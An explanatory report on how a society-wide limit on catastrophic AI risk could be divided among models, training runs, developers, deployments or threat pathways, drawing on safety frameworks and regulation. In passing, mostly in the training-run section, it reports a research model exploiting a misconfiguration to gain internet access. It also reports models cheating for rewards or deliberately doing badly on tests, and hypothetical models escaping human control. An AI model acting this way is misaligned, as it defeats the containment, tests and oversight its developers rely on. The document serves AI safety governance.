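# Choosing the unit for dividing a catastrophic AI risk target: model, training run, developer, deployment or threat pathway

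## What it means to divide a risk target, and the five things it can be divided by

A risk target is a limit on the total probability of a catastrophe over a stated period, such as a year. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and ships have used numerical risk limits for decades. Recently, AI governance researchers have asked whether frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, should have them too.

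If a society settled on a risk target, it would cover everyone's AI at once, so no single company could tell from the target alone what it was allowed to do. Someone would have to divide the target, and would first have to choose a unit to divide it by. There are five obvious candidates: the model, the training run that produces a model, the developer, the deployment (a model put to use in a particular system) and the threat pathway (a chain of steps from an AI capability to a catastrophe). The choice determines who has to reduce their risk when the total is too high.

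Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it is. A complete risk target specifies both, along with a time period. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a large language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. This target describes the event instead of giving a figure for its severity, but in the long run they would prefer a single number, probability multiplied by severity. They call the aggregate risk from AI that society is willing to accept "risk tolerance".

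The target's time period also needs thought. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit AI because it fits the business cycle, but they note that a group developing a biological weapon may need several years, so the harm would fall outside that period. A yearly target needs a rule on whether to count such a catastrophe in the year the AI system helped or the year people died.

A target is also different from a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do. He rejects the picture of AI development as a dice throw with a fixed probability of disaster. Any risk target rests on the same assumption, because there would be no point in giving anyone a share of a probability that nobody could change.

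### Every limit has a unit

In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million per plant-year. Koessler and colleagues report both limits, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the much vaguer criteria used for AI. The unit in each limit, a flight-hour or a plant-year, matters as much as the number, although the number gets most of the attention.

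Campos and colleagues convert the aviation limit into one catastrophic event per 114,155 plane-years. They divide a billion hours by the 8,760 hours in a year, so a plane-year here means a year of continuous flight. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, the same limit is three in a million per aircraft per year. Both figures describe the same level of safety. But a regulator who wrote the per-aircraft figure into law would give a busy aircraft and an idle one the same yearly risk allowance, whereas the hourly limit gives the busy one more.

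The *unit of account* is the thing a regulator counts risk by and assigns shares of the risk target to. Aviation uses the flight-hour, but AI has no agreed equivalent, and the model, training run, developer, deployment and threat pathway are all still candidates.

### From one total to many shares

Say the target is one in 10,000 per year (an invented figure), the unit is the developer, and there are five developers. Equal division gives each a share of two in 100,000. Write $T$ for the target, $s_i$ for the share of unit $i$, and $p_i$ for the probability that unit $i$ brings about a catastrophe within the year. If every unit keeps within its share, then

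$$P(\text{catastrophe}) \le p_1 + \dots + p_n \le s_1 + \dots + s_n = T.$$

The first step works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. But it requires every possible catastrophe to belong to at least one account, which is hard to ensure. Koessler and colleagues propose the legal but-for test as a minimum condition for attributing a harm to a model: would the harm have occurred without the model? Suppose an attacker could have used either of two equally capable models. If one had been unavailable, the attack would have gone ahead with the other, so neither model passes the test. The attack then belongs to no account, and the sum is too low. Attributing the attack to both models would keep the inequality true but count the attack twice.

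The choice of baseline can also leave risk uncounted. *Absolute risk* is the whole risk that a unit poses, while *marginal risk* is what the unit adds to a baseline, such as a world with the models already on the market. Koessler and colleagues usually favour the marginal measure where AI worsens an existing danger such as cyberattack, though they concede that it is often unclear whether the baseline should include today's AI systems, and if so, whose. Marginal figures are poorly suited to dividing a total, because if each developer counts only what it adds to its rivals' products, all of them can report very little while the absolute risk climbs. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can build up unnoticed in this way when baselines keep shifting.

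Shares are also easy to mistake for *per-unit ceilings*, because the two can be identical at first. If each of the five developers has a fixed ceiling of two in 100,000, the total is again one in 10,000. If a sixth developer arrives, it gets its own ceiling of two in 100,000, and the total can rise to 1.2 in 10,000 without any developer exceeding its ceiling. Under shares of a fixed total, the other five shares must shrink to make room for the sixth. With equal division, each developer's share becomes about 1.7 in 100,000.

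The aviation and nuclear limits are ceilings. A fleet exactly at the aviation limit that flew ten million hours a year would expect one such failure in a century. If it flew ten times as much, it would expect one a decade, even though every flight hour still met the limit. That may be tolerable for air crashes, which are terrible but limited in scale. It is much less tolerable for an event bad enough to need a society-wide limit, in an industry that can add products faster than airlines add planes.

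A regulator can tighten a ceiling as the number of units grows, but it is then in effect dividing a total. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios or a shorter period, because it then covers a smaller share of the overall risk. Their example is US rocket-launch rules, which once set a separate limit for each hazard.

### One company in five sets of accounts

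A developer here is the company or group of companies that trains a model and decides on its release. Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has a large model, Alder, and a small one, Birch. It made them in three training runs, each measured by the number of computing operations (FLOP) it used. The first run produced Alder, the second trained Alder further so that it could operate a computer, and the third produced Birch.

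Larkfield sells a chat app and a coding agent that run on Alder, and a customer-service tool that runs on Birch. Its engineers also use Alder to write research code. This last use is *internal deployment*, which means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public has access. The four uses count as separate deployments, three of them of Alder, because each has its own tools, users and safeguards.

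Which account covers the risk that a criminal group uses the coding agent to break into a power grid's control systems?

| Unit of account | Larkfield's entries | Where the grid attack goes | What else uses up the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | Alder | The chat app, and the engineers' use of Alder |
| Training run | 3 | The first run, the second, or both | Every other danger that the run made possible |
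| Developer | 1 | Larkfield | Birch, and everything else Larkfield does |
| Deployment | 4 | The coding agent | Other misuse and failures of the coding agent |
| Threat pathway | None of its own | Cyberattack | Cyberattacks through every other developer's models |

The grid attack and its probability are the same in every row, but the other risks that share its portion of the target differ. When the target is divided by model, the attack shares a portion with anything that might go wrong in the chat app. When it is divided by threat pathway, the attack shares a portion with attacks that run through Larkfield's rivals, and Larkfield has no portion of its own unless somebody divides the pathway again. Only the training-run row needs a rule for splitting the attack's risk between runs, because the attack requires both Alder's knowledge of software, which came mostly from the first run, and its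 ability to act on that knowledge, which came mostly from the second.

### The unit, the party that answers for it, and the trigger

Every unit of account needs a party that answers for it, usually a company, because a unit such as a flight-hour cannot itself be fined. Units and parties need not match one to one. Larkfield would answer for two models if the unit were the model, or for four deployments if it were the deployment. It is not clear who would answer for the cyberattack pathway.

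A *coverage trigger*, by contrast, is the property that brings a model or a firm under a rule, such as training compute or revenue. The EU AI Act uses compute as a trigger. It classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and it requires the companies that provide them to evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act has no unit of account here because it sets no quantity of risk to divide. Koessler and colleagues note that it does not define its risk categories by likelihood and severity of harm.

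Arguments about what AI rules should attach to are often about triggers, and even sound arguments of this kind may give little reason to choose one unit over another. For example, compute is easy to measure early, so it is a handy filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It would still be useful for that if regulators then counted risk by developer or by deployment.

### Whether anyone has adopted a total

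No government or developer appears to have adopted a numerical total for catastrophic AI risk by December 2026. The evidence is stronger for developers than for governments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria and found none that expresses the risk the company will accept as severity times probability. This is the most thorough check of developers, but a number published since then in an obscure document could have been missed.

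Some companies put a number on severity. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's threshold for misuse as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company attaches a probability to these harms, and a risk target needs both a severity and a probability before it can be divided.

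Developers mostly use *capability thresholds*, levels of model ability at which they require more safeguards. Meta, for instance, sets its thresholds by how much a model would contribute to carrying out a threat scenario. Ziosi and colleagues describe capability thresholds as the usual practice for frontier AI, but object that they capture the possibility of harm while often neglecting outside factors that affect how likely it is. Koessler and colleagues give a reasonable defense of the practice. They think limits on risk are better in principle, but that present estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They advise using a risk limit to help set capability thresholds and then relying mainly on those thresholds.

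The proposals of late 2026 follow the same pattern. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would let the US government block a model that puts at least 50 people at risk of serious harm or death, or threatens at least $1 billion in property damage. In Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), the severity again has a number, but the likelihood is described only as "imminent". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Amodei's essay of the same month includes mandatory safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing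 their models further, according to the summary in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Such thresholds could eventually include a yearly probability, but there is none in the summary.

The closest thing to an actual division is in a research paper, and it divides something much smaller. *CENTRY* (2026) gives one AI system a total risk budget $B$ and splits it into maximum risks for its datasets, its hardware and its models:

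$$B = B^{(D)} + B^{(H)} + B^{(M)}.$$

The system is acceptable if its risk stays within $B$. A society-wide target would need the same form, a fixed total with shares that add up to it. But $B$ covers only the risk from a single system, so a thousand systems that each kept to their own $B$ would again have a thousand separate ceilings rather than shares of one total.

Campos and colleagues want regulators to choose the number through democratically legitimate processes, and Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate body to choose it. The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, comes close to this position. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the matters still to settle and calls for public discussion of them.

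### What a unit has to be good for

No overall risk target is in force, so nobody can observe the five ways of dividing one in practice. Most of the evidence has to come from the related dispute over what AI rules should attach to. That evidence applies only in part, but it can still help with some practical questions.

One criterion is whether each share of the target has a responsible party that a regulator can reach and that can change or withdraw whatever is using up the share. If a company is responsible for a risk it cannot reduce, the regulator can fine it, but the fine will not lower the risk.

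Somebody also has to estimate the risk of each unit well enough to tell whether it is within its share, and the companies with the most information also have a reason to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues point out. The estimate would probably rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. A safety case is hard to write for a single product with known users, and harder for a threat pathway that runs through a dozen companies, because it is not obvious who would hold the evidence.

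When the total risk exceeds the target, someone has to reduce it. Depending on the unit, the reduction can fall on the largest developer, the newest product or whoever trains the next model, even if every risk estimate stays the same.

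## Counting by model

AI companies already make their main safety decisions one model at a time. Each model has a release date, a record of tests, and someone at the company who decides whether to release it. If a regulator gave each model a share of the risk target, the company could check the model against that share as part of the release decision, while it can still hold the model back.

Existing safety reports are also organized by model. Most large developers publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, also agree to send regulators a safety report on each covered model before putting it on the market.

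A single large model usually underlies many products. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) focuses on models instead of the systems built on them for this reason. If Larkfield's large model, Alder, can plan a cyberattack, the chat app, the coding agent and the engineers' research tool all inherit some of that ability. One round of tests on Alder can reveal that ability for all three products.

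### What a judgment about one model contains

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU law, sets out the steps of such a decision. OpenAI first identifies how its models could contribute to severe harm through cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, manipulation of the public, or loss of human control. The framework's definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The death threshold is far below the thousands of deaths in the company's older Preparedness Framework, so the events counted for even one company could differ depending on which definition a regulator adopted.

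Before release, OpenAI tests whether a model may have reached a higher tier of dangerous ability. A low score can help rule a tier out, but a high score does not prove that the model has reached it, so the company also considers other evidence, such as attacks by expert testers and evaluations by outside organisations. It treats the abilities it finds as a minimum, because users may later get more out of the model than the testers did. It has sometimes assumed that a model had reached a tier when it could not rule this out.

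OpenAI then judges the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why, and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold.

Most of this procedure could serve a risk target with little change. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm in every area except manipulation, where its methods are at an early stage. But it describes the acceptable level of risk through tiers and safety margins, whereas a share of a risk target would have to be expressed as a yearly probability. The estimate would also depend on how complete the list of scenarios is, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

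### Where one model ends

Suppose Larkfield updates Alder every six weeks. It also sells a faster, compressed version and trains a small model, Alder Mini, to imitate Alder's answers, a technique called distillation. A hospital then fine-tunes Alder, training it a little further on medical records. Larkfield could reasonably count all of these as one model, while a critic could reasonably count a dozen.

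Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 treat whatever the original provider does to a model after the large initial training run as part of the same model's life. An outside company that modifies the model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Larkfield used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train Alder, the hospital would take on a provider's duties only if it used more than 10^25 FLOP, which is far more than any hospital is likely to use.

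The one-third threshold is workable for deciding who owes duties under the AI Act but poor for counting risk, because someone can train a model out of refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of that computing power. The modified copy could be far more dangerous than Alder, yet whoever made it would not become a provider under the compute rule. The extra risk would have to be counted in Larkfield's account for Alder, or it would not be counted at all.

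The Commission's other line has a different weakness: if six-weekly updates all belong to one model, Alder could change a great deal over two years while keeping the share that the regulator set for the original. Distillation is likely to cause the opposite problem. Alder Mini may share none of Alder's internal numbers and still be able to do much of what Alder can. If it counts as a new model and receives its own share, Larkfield's total allowance grows even though the company has mostly repackaged an ability it already had, so a company could gain by relabelling its models.

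A better boundary might come from the written justification that OpenAI describes. Two versions would count as one model as long as the same safety argument covered both, and the newer version would count as a new model once a condition of that argument failed. This boundary follows the risk more closely than one based on compute. But the company writes the argument, so a regulator would need to check its conditions instead of accepting the company's word that an update changed nothing important.

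### Ten small steps

Judging models one by one faces a serious objection, even with a perfect definition of "one model". Companies often judge a new model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to a baseline. If that baseline includes the models already on the market, every release can look harmless while total risk keeps rising.

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly probability of a catastrophe. Write $R_0$ for the risk before the first release and $m_k$ for what release number $k$ adds to the risk at that moment. After $n$ releases the risk is

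$$R_n = R_0 + m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n.$$

Ten releases that each add 0.1 percentage points of risk raise the total by one percentage point. (If each release instead carries an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the total is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or 0.996%.) Five developers that each make two big releases a year would reach that total in one year. If the target is 0.5% and the starting risk is zero, the sixth release would exceed it, even though every company had honestly passed its test.

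Lowering the limit for each release does not help much, because a company can spread a model's risk over several releases. Suppose the limit drops to 0.05 points and a company has a model that would add 0.1. It can release a half-trained version in March and the finished one in June. Each release adds 0.05 points and passes, but by June the public has the same model and the full 0.1 points of added risk. A regulator could prevent this by limiting how much risk a company adds in a year, but the limit would then apply to the developer rather than the model.

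*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, traces the problem to the choice of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they refer to, and warns that post-AI baselines can make each model look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It does not measure how much the combined risk has risen. It recommends that developers state their baseline, disclose more about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The last recommendation is hard to follow without an estimate of the combined risk, and no single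 developer has a reason to maintain one.

Comparing a new system with the existing one can be valid when the new one replaces the old. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Such an organisation often cannot measure how many errors either one makes, because the right answers arrive late or never, so it compares the two directly. If the AI system is no more dangerous than the old process, total risk does not rise, because the old process stops.

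New AI models often don't replace the old ones. People who have downloaded a model can keep running it for as long as they like, and a rival's model stays on sale whatever Larkfield does. A company that switches off an old model on its own servers does remove that model's risk, and the sum above would overstate the total if every company did this. But comparing a new model with existing ones is much less reassuring when the existing ones remain available.

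### Measuring against a competitor

Some companies go further and use a competitor's model as a reason to weaken their own safeguards. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, looked for this in the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of the organisations referred to it, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

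Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, the policy allowed this whenever another developer had passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the US government to act on the overall risk. OpenAI's April 2025 conditions were stricter. The company had to rigorously confirm the rival's position, judge that loosening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

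The idea behind these clauses is that if a terrorist can get the same help from another company's model, strict safeguards on Alder annoy Larkfield's customers and may protect almost nobody. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable, but point out that it holds only if the terrorist knows the other model exists and can help, is able to switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

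The idea works less well outside deliberate misuse. Accidents tend to increase with the number of people using a poorly protected model, so a second such model adds victims even if it is identical to the first. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control, and say a second such model could double the probability. That is close to right if the two would fail independently. If both companies used the same training method and it had a hidden flaw, the models would tend to fail together, and the second would add less than one percentage point. It could also add more, because escaped models might help each other.

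A company would need good information about its rival's models before it could rely on any of this, and companies struggle to get such information even about their own. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A rival would know less about the model than Anthropic did, and would save money by concluding that the model was highly capable and poorly safeguarded.

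Meta's framework of February 2025 came closest to writing this problem into a rule. A model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophe scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this is the but-for test, under which two equally dangerous models would each keep the other below the threshold. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applied the wording, so it may have avoided this result.

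Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends a career in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but some courts hold every owner liable anyway. A regulator could similarly count the whole risk against each model that could have caused the harm. The double counting would make companies reduce risk by more than the target requires. That seems a better error than leaving the risk out, though companies with strong safeguards could fairly complain if they had to make further reductions because of a careless rival.

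Competitor clauses can also change what companies do, because one careless developer can lower the standard for every company that measures itself against it. The standard can also fall gradually, as each company makes a small, defensible reduction. EU rules do not clearly prevent this. According to Williams and colleagues, the Code of Practice appears to let companies compare themselves with openly available models when deciding how well to secure their own against theft, but it is less clear whether they may do the same for other safety measures.

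### Fixing the baseline

The most direct reply is to use a fixed baseline. OpenAI does this for part of its framework. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. That comparison stays the same however many dangerous models other companies release. OpenAI's baseline for cyber risk moves, because the lowest tier includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which improve every year and can include other companies' models.

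A fixed baseline can still allow for some changes in the world. Under its first policy, Anthropic could relax the safeguards on a model if defences against attack improved or if dangerous information became widely available. It could not count the effect of other companies' language models, because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. This is a good compromise, because a better vaccine lowers the risk from a model, while a second dangerous model does not.

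Fixing the baseline makes the danger visible, but the resulting shares do not add up to the total. If each of the ten releases can do everything the earlier ones could, an attacker needs only the latest.

| Percentage points of yearly risk | 1st release | 5th release | 10th release | Sum of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the models already on the market | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Compared with a world without AI | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

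With the fixed baseline, the tenth model's figure is one full point, which shows the accumulated risk that the moving baseline hides. But the ten figures sum to 5.5 points when the real total is one, because each later model's figure counts the earlier models' dangers again. A regulator could use the fixed baseline to set a ceiling for each model, but would also need a rule for removing the overlap to divide a total among them.

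The figures for added risk sum correctly, provided that somebody records every release in order and never resets the count, but they are unfair to companies that release first. If two companies release equally dangerous models a week apart, the first may be assigned nearly all the added risk and the second almost none. A company's share of the target would then depend partly on release order, and a company with a dangerous model would have an incentive to wait for another to release first.

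Absolute risk requires no baseline, and it is what a society-wide target limits. But it is also the hardest quantity to estimate, because catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and have left little data. A regulator would still need a rule for counting attacks that several models could have enabled.

### One analysis for a family of models

A regulator could also require closely related models to be assessed together, with one share of the risk target for Alder, its updates, the compressed version and Alder Mini. Larkfield would then gain nothing by splitting a release in two, because both parts would draw on the same share. The EU Code of Practice already lets a company cover several models in one report when the risk assessment of one makes no sense without the others.

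British safety regulators have long worried about the same kind of slicing. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its inspectors that companies should consider the "full picture" of a risk, not just single hazards, a slice of time, or one location after another. In one version of the trick, often called salami slicing, an employer divides a dangerous job among several workers, which makes each worker's risk look low but leaves the expected number of injuries unchanged. Rules on major industrial accidents apply the same principle, so a large chemical plant has to submit a safety report for the whole site and not just for individual installations.

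HSE accepts examining the parts of a system separately for other purposes. A safety measure may cost too much to install across a whole system but still be worth having at the most dangerous location, and inspectors expect companies to check for this. The same approach would suit models. Larkfield could test Alder Mini separately to decide which safeguards it needs, while the regulator judged whether the risk from the whole Alder family was acceptable.

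The guidance is also relevant to the competitor clauses. HSE warns companies not to assume that a practice is good because the whole industry follows it. A factory can relax its safety measures when circumstances change, but only if the new measures still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so a competitor's lower standards would not be enough.

The precedent is useful but limited. The guidance dates from 2001, and HSE was reviewing it in June 2025. It concerns whether a company has done enough to reduce its risks, so it supports adding the slices together but doesn't explain how to divide a national total. HSE also asks companies to assess only risks they can control or whose consequences they can mitigate. That would cover everything Larkfield sells, but not the cumulative effect of ten models from five companies.

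Nuclear regulation goes a little further. The assessment principles of the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) take account of other hazardous facilities on or off the site. A nuclear plant has only a few such facilities nearby, and they stay where they are. A similar analysis for an AI model would have to cover every other model an attacker could use, and there may be more of them next month. To keep it up to date, Larkfield would need information that its rivals have good commercial reasons to withhold, so the regulator would have to combine the accounts itself. If the regulator widened the family to include Birch and everything else Larkfield makes, it would be counting by developer rather than by model.

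## Counting by training run

A training run ends before anybody can sell the model it produces, so a regulator who counted by run could act earlier than one who waited for a release. Companies also plan their largest runs carefully, because each one ties up a lot of expensive hardware. At the start of a year, a regulator could ask every company which large runs it planned to begin and divide the risk target among those runs.

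The usual measure of a run's size is its *training compute*, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes a detailed case for using it in regulation. One A100, an Nvidia chip used to train AI models, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed, so a run of 10^25 operations would take at least 5,300 of them about ten weeks. A company can estimate the total before it starts, from the model's design and the amount of training data, and it has good commercial reasons to get the estimate right. The firm that supplies the computing power can check the figure without seeing the design or the data.

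Evading a limit on compute also has a drawback for a company, because using less compute with the same training method produces a weaker model, which is probably less dangerous too. Tests of a model's abilities are easier to game, since a company can choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly on them. Because compute is expensive, a high limit doesn't affect most small firms and academics. Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million, ten times the cost of a 10^25 run.

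### How the law uses compute

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The company must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It can rebut the presumption with evidence that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users.

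The US executive order of October 2023 set a higher threshold of 10^26 operations and required companies to report current and planned runs above it, along with the results of safety tests. SB 1047, a Californian bill, also covered models above 10^26. Critics objected that more and more models would pass the threshold as computing became cheaper, and a later amendment also required that the compute cost at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

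In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported to exceed 10^25 operations and several more that probably did, but none reported above 10^26. The compute used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest runs would be nearly thirty times larger by the end of 2026, well past the American threshold of 10^26. This growth matters more for a risk target than for a reporting rule. If ten large runs a year become a hundred, a reporting rule produces more paperwork, but each run's equal share of a fixed risk target falls to a tenth of what it was.

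Defenders of compute thresholds treat compute as a rough indicator of risk. According to Heim and Koessler, more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk. Because each of these correlations is loose, they would use compute only as an initial filter. A company whose model crossed the threshold would notify the regulator and test the model more closely, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. Koessler and colleagues, in their work on risk thresholds, also hold that compute thresholds should not determine whether an activity may proceed. EU law has a similar filter for online platforms, which must assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users, even though a platform does not become dangerous at exactly that number.

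This is a sound defence of compute as a coverage trigger. But a filter leaves a gap in a risk target, because runs below the line carry some risk and receive no share. A regulator would have to hold back part of the target for them:

$$T = s_1 + \dots + s_n + r.$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the shares of the large runs and $r$ is a reserve for all the runs too small to count. Nobody would be responsible for the reserve, and it might have to be large, because small runs can produce capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics. SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

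### Danger during the run

Compute thresholds use a training run to predict what the finished model will be able to do. In 2026, OpenAI gave a different reason to pay attention to runs: something can go badly wrong during one.

The concern is mainly with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A model learning to write software or operate a computer needs tools and somewhere to run its code, so it may be able to affect real systems long before release. It can also learn to earn rewards by cheating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) places frontier reinforcement-learning runs among the company's highest-risk work, because they can combine advanced abilities with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks.

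One example of the danger occurred in September 2026, when one of OpenAI's research models exploited a misconfiguration and briefly gained limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October with internet access barred, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

On 28 September, during that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

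The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors what it does. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the review. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the case and for the response to any incident. If staff do not acknowledge a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

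A unit of account needs people who answer for it and a way to stop it, and these guidelines provide both. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases. It also described separate safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before its public release.

Safety cases have usually been about deployment, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them that way. A safety case for a training run is harder to write because the model keeps changing after the company has made the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) nevertheless extends the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning. In its sketches of safety cases, Anthropic proposes that a case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability that training or deploying a system causes a catastrophe.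 A regulator could compare that bound with the run's share of the risk target.

The bound would be difficult to keep up to date. A company might estimate a low probability of escape because its containment has survived every attack so far. Three weeks after OpenAI resumed training, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. Any estimate that relied on that system being secure would have needed revising mid-run. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a discovery that might invalidate a safety case should trigger a plan to pause all the runs it affects.

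The guidelines are also narrower than a society-wide risk target. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that they cover reinforcement-learning training but not internal or external deployment. If a training run's share of the target had the same scope, it would cover an escape during training but not a terrorist's use of the finished model a year later. To cover both, the company would have to predict before the run who would use the model, with what tools and for how long. The narrow share is far more workable, but the target would then need a second unit for risks after training.

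### Where one run ends

Training runs are harder to count than they appear. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would rather regulate companies, list several questions that a compute-based rule must answer. They accept that each question has possible answers, but doubt that lawmakers can write them clearly enough and keep up with changes in training. States might also choose different answers, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

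One question is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. Recital 111, a legal note attached to the AI Act, includes this compute in the model's total, along with the compute used for fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only *pre-training*, the large initial run. They argue that the evidence linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute, and that remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden.

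The 1% figure is out of date. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the later stages at 10 to 20% of a model's training compute, and many expected the proportion to rise. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as using five to twenty times the original compute. They would leave those improvements to the capability tests, which is reasonable if compute is only a filter. But a regulator who gave shares of the risk target only to pre-training runs would miss much of what makes the finished model dangerous, including most of the danger that OpenAI's guidelines address.

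Counting by training run also requires a rule for restarts, because training often fails partway through and the developer starts again from a saved copy. A compute threshold must specify whether the repeated work counts twice, and a risk target must specify whether the restarted run gets a new share. If it does, a company can increase its allowance by stopping and starting. If it does not, a company could resume an old run with new tools and more dangerous data while keeping a share meant for a much less dangerous run.

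If models learn continuously while people use them, a training run might never end. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether training compute should include all the compute used to run the model. For a risk target, the distinction between a run and a deployment would largely disappear.

They also imagine a company using a large model to discover a more efficient design, then training a new model below the compute threshold. The new model's abilities would come partly from the earlier run, but it is hard to say how much, especially if human researchers helped.

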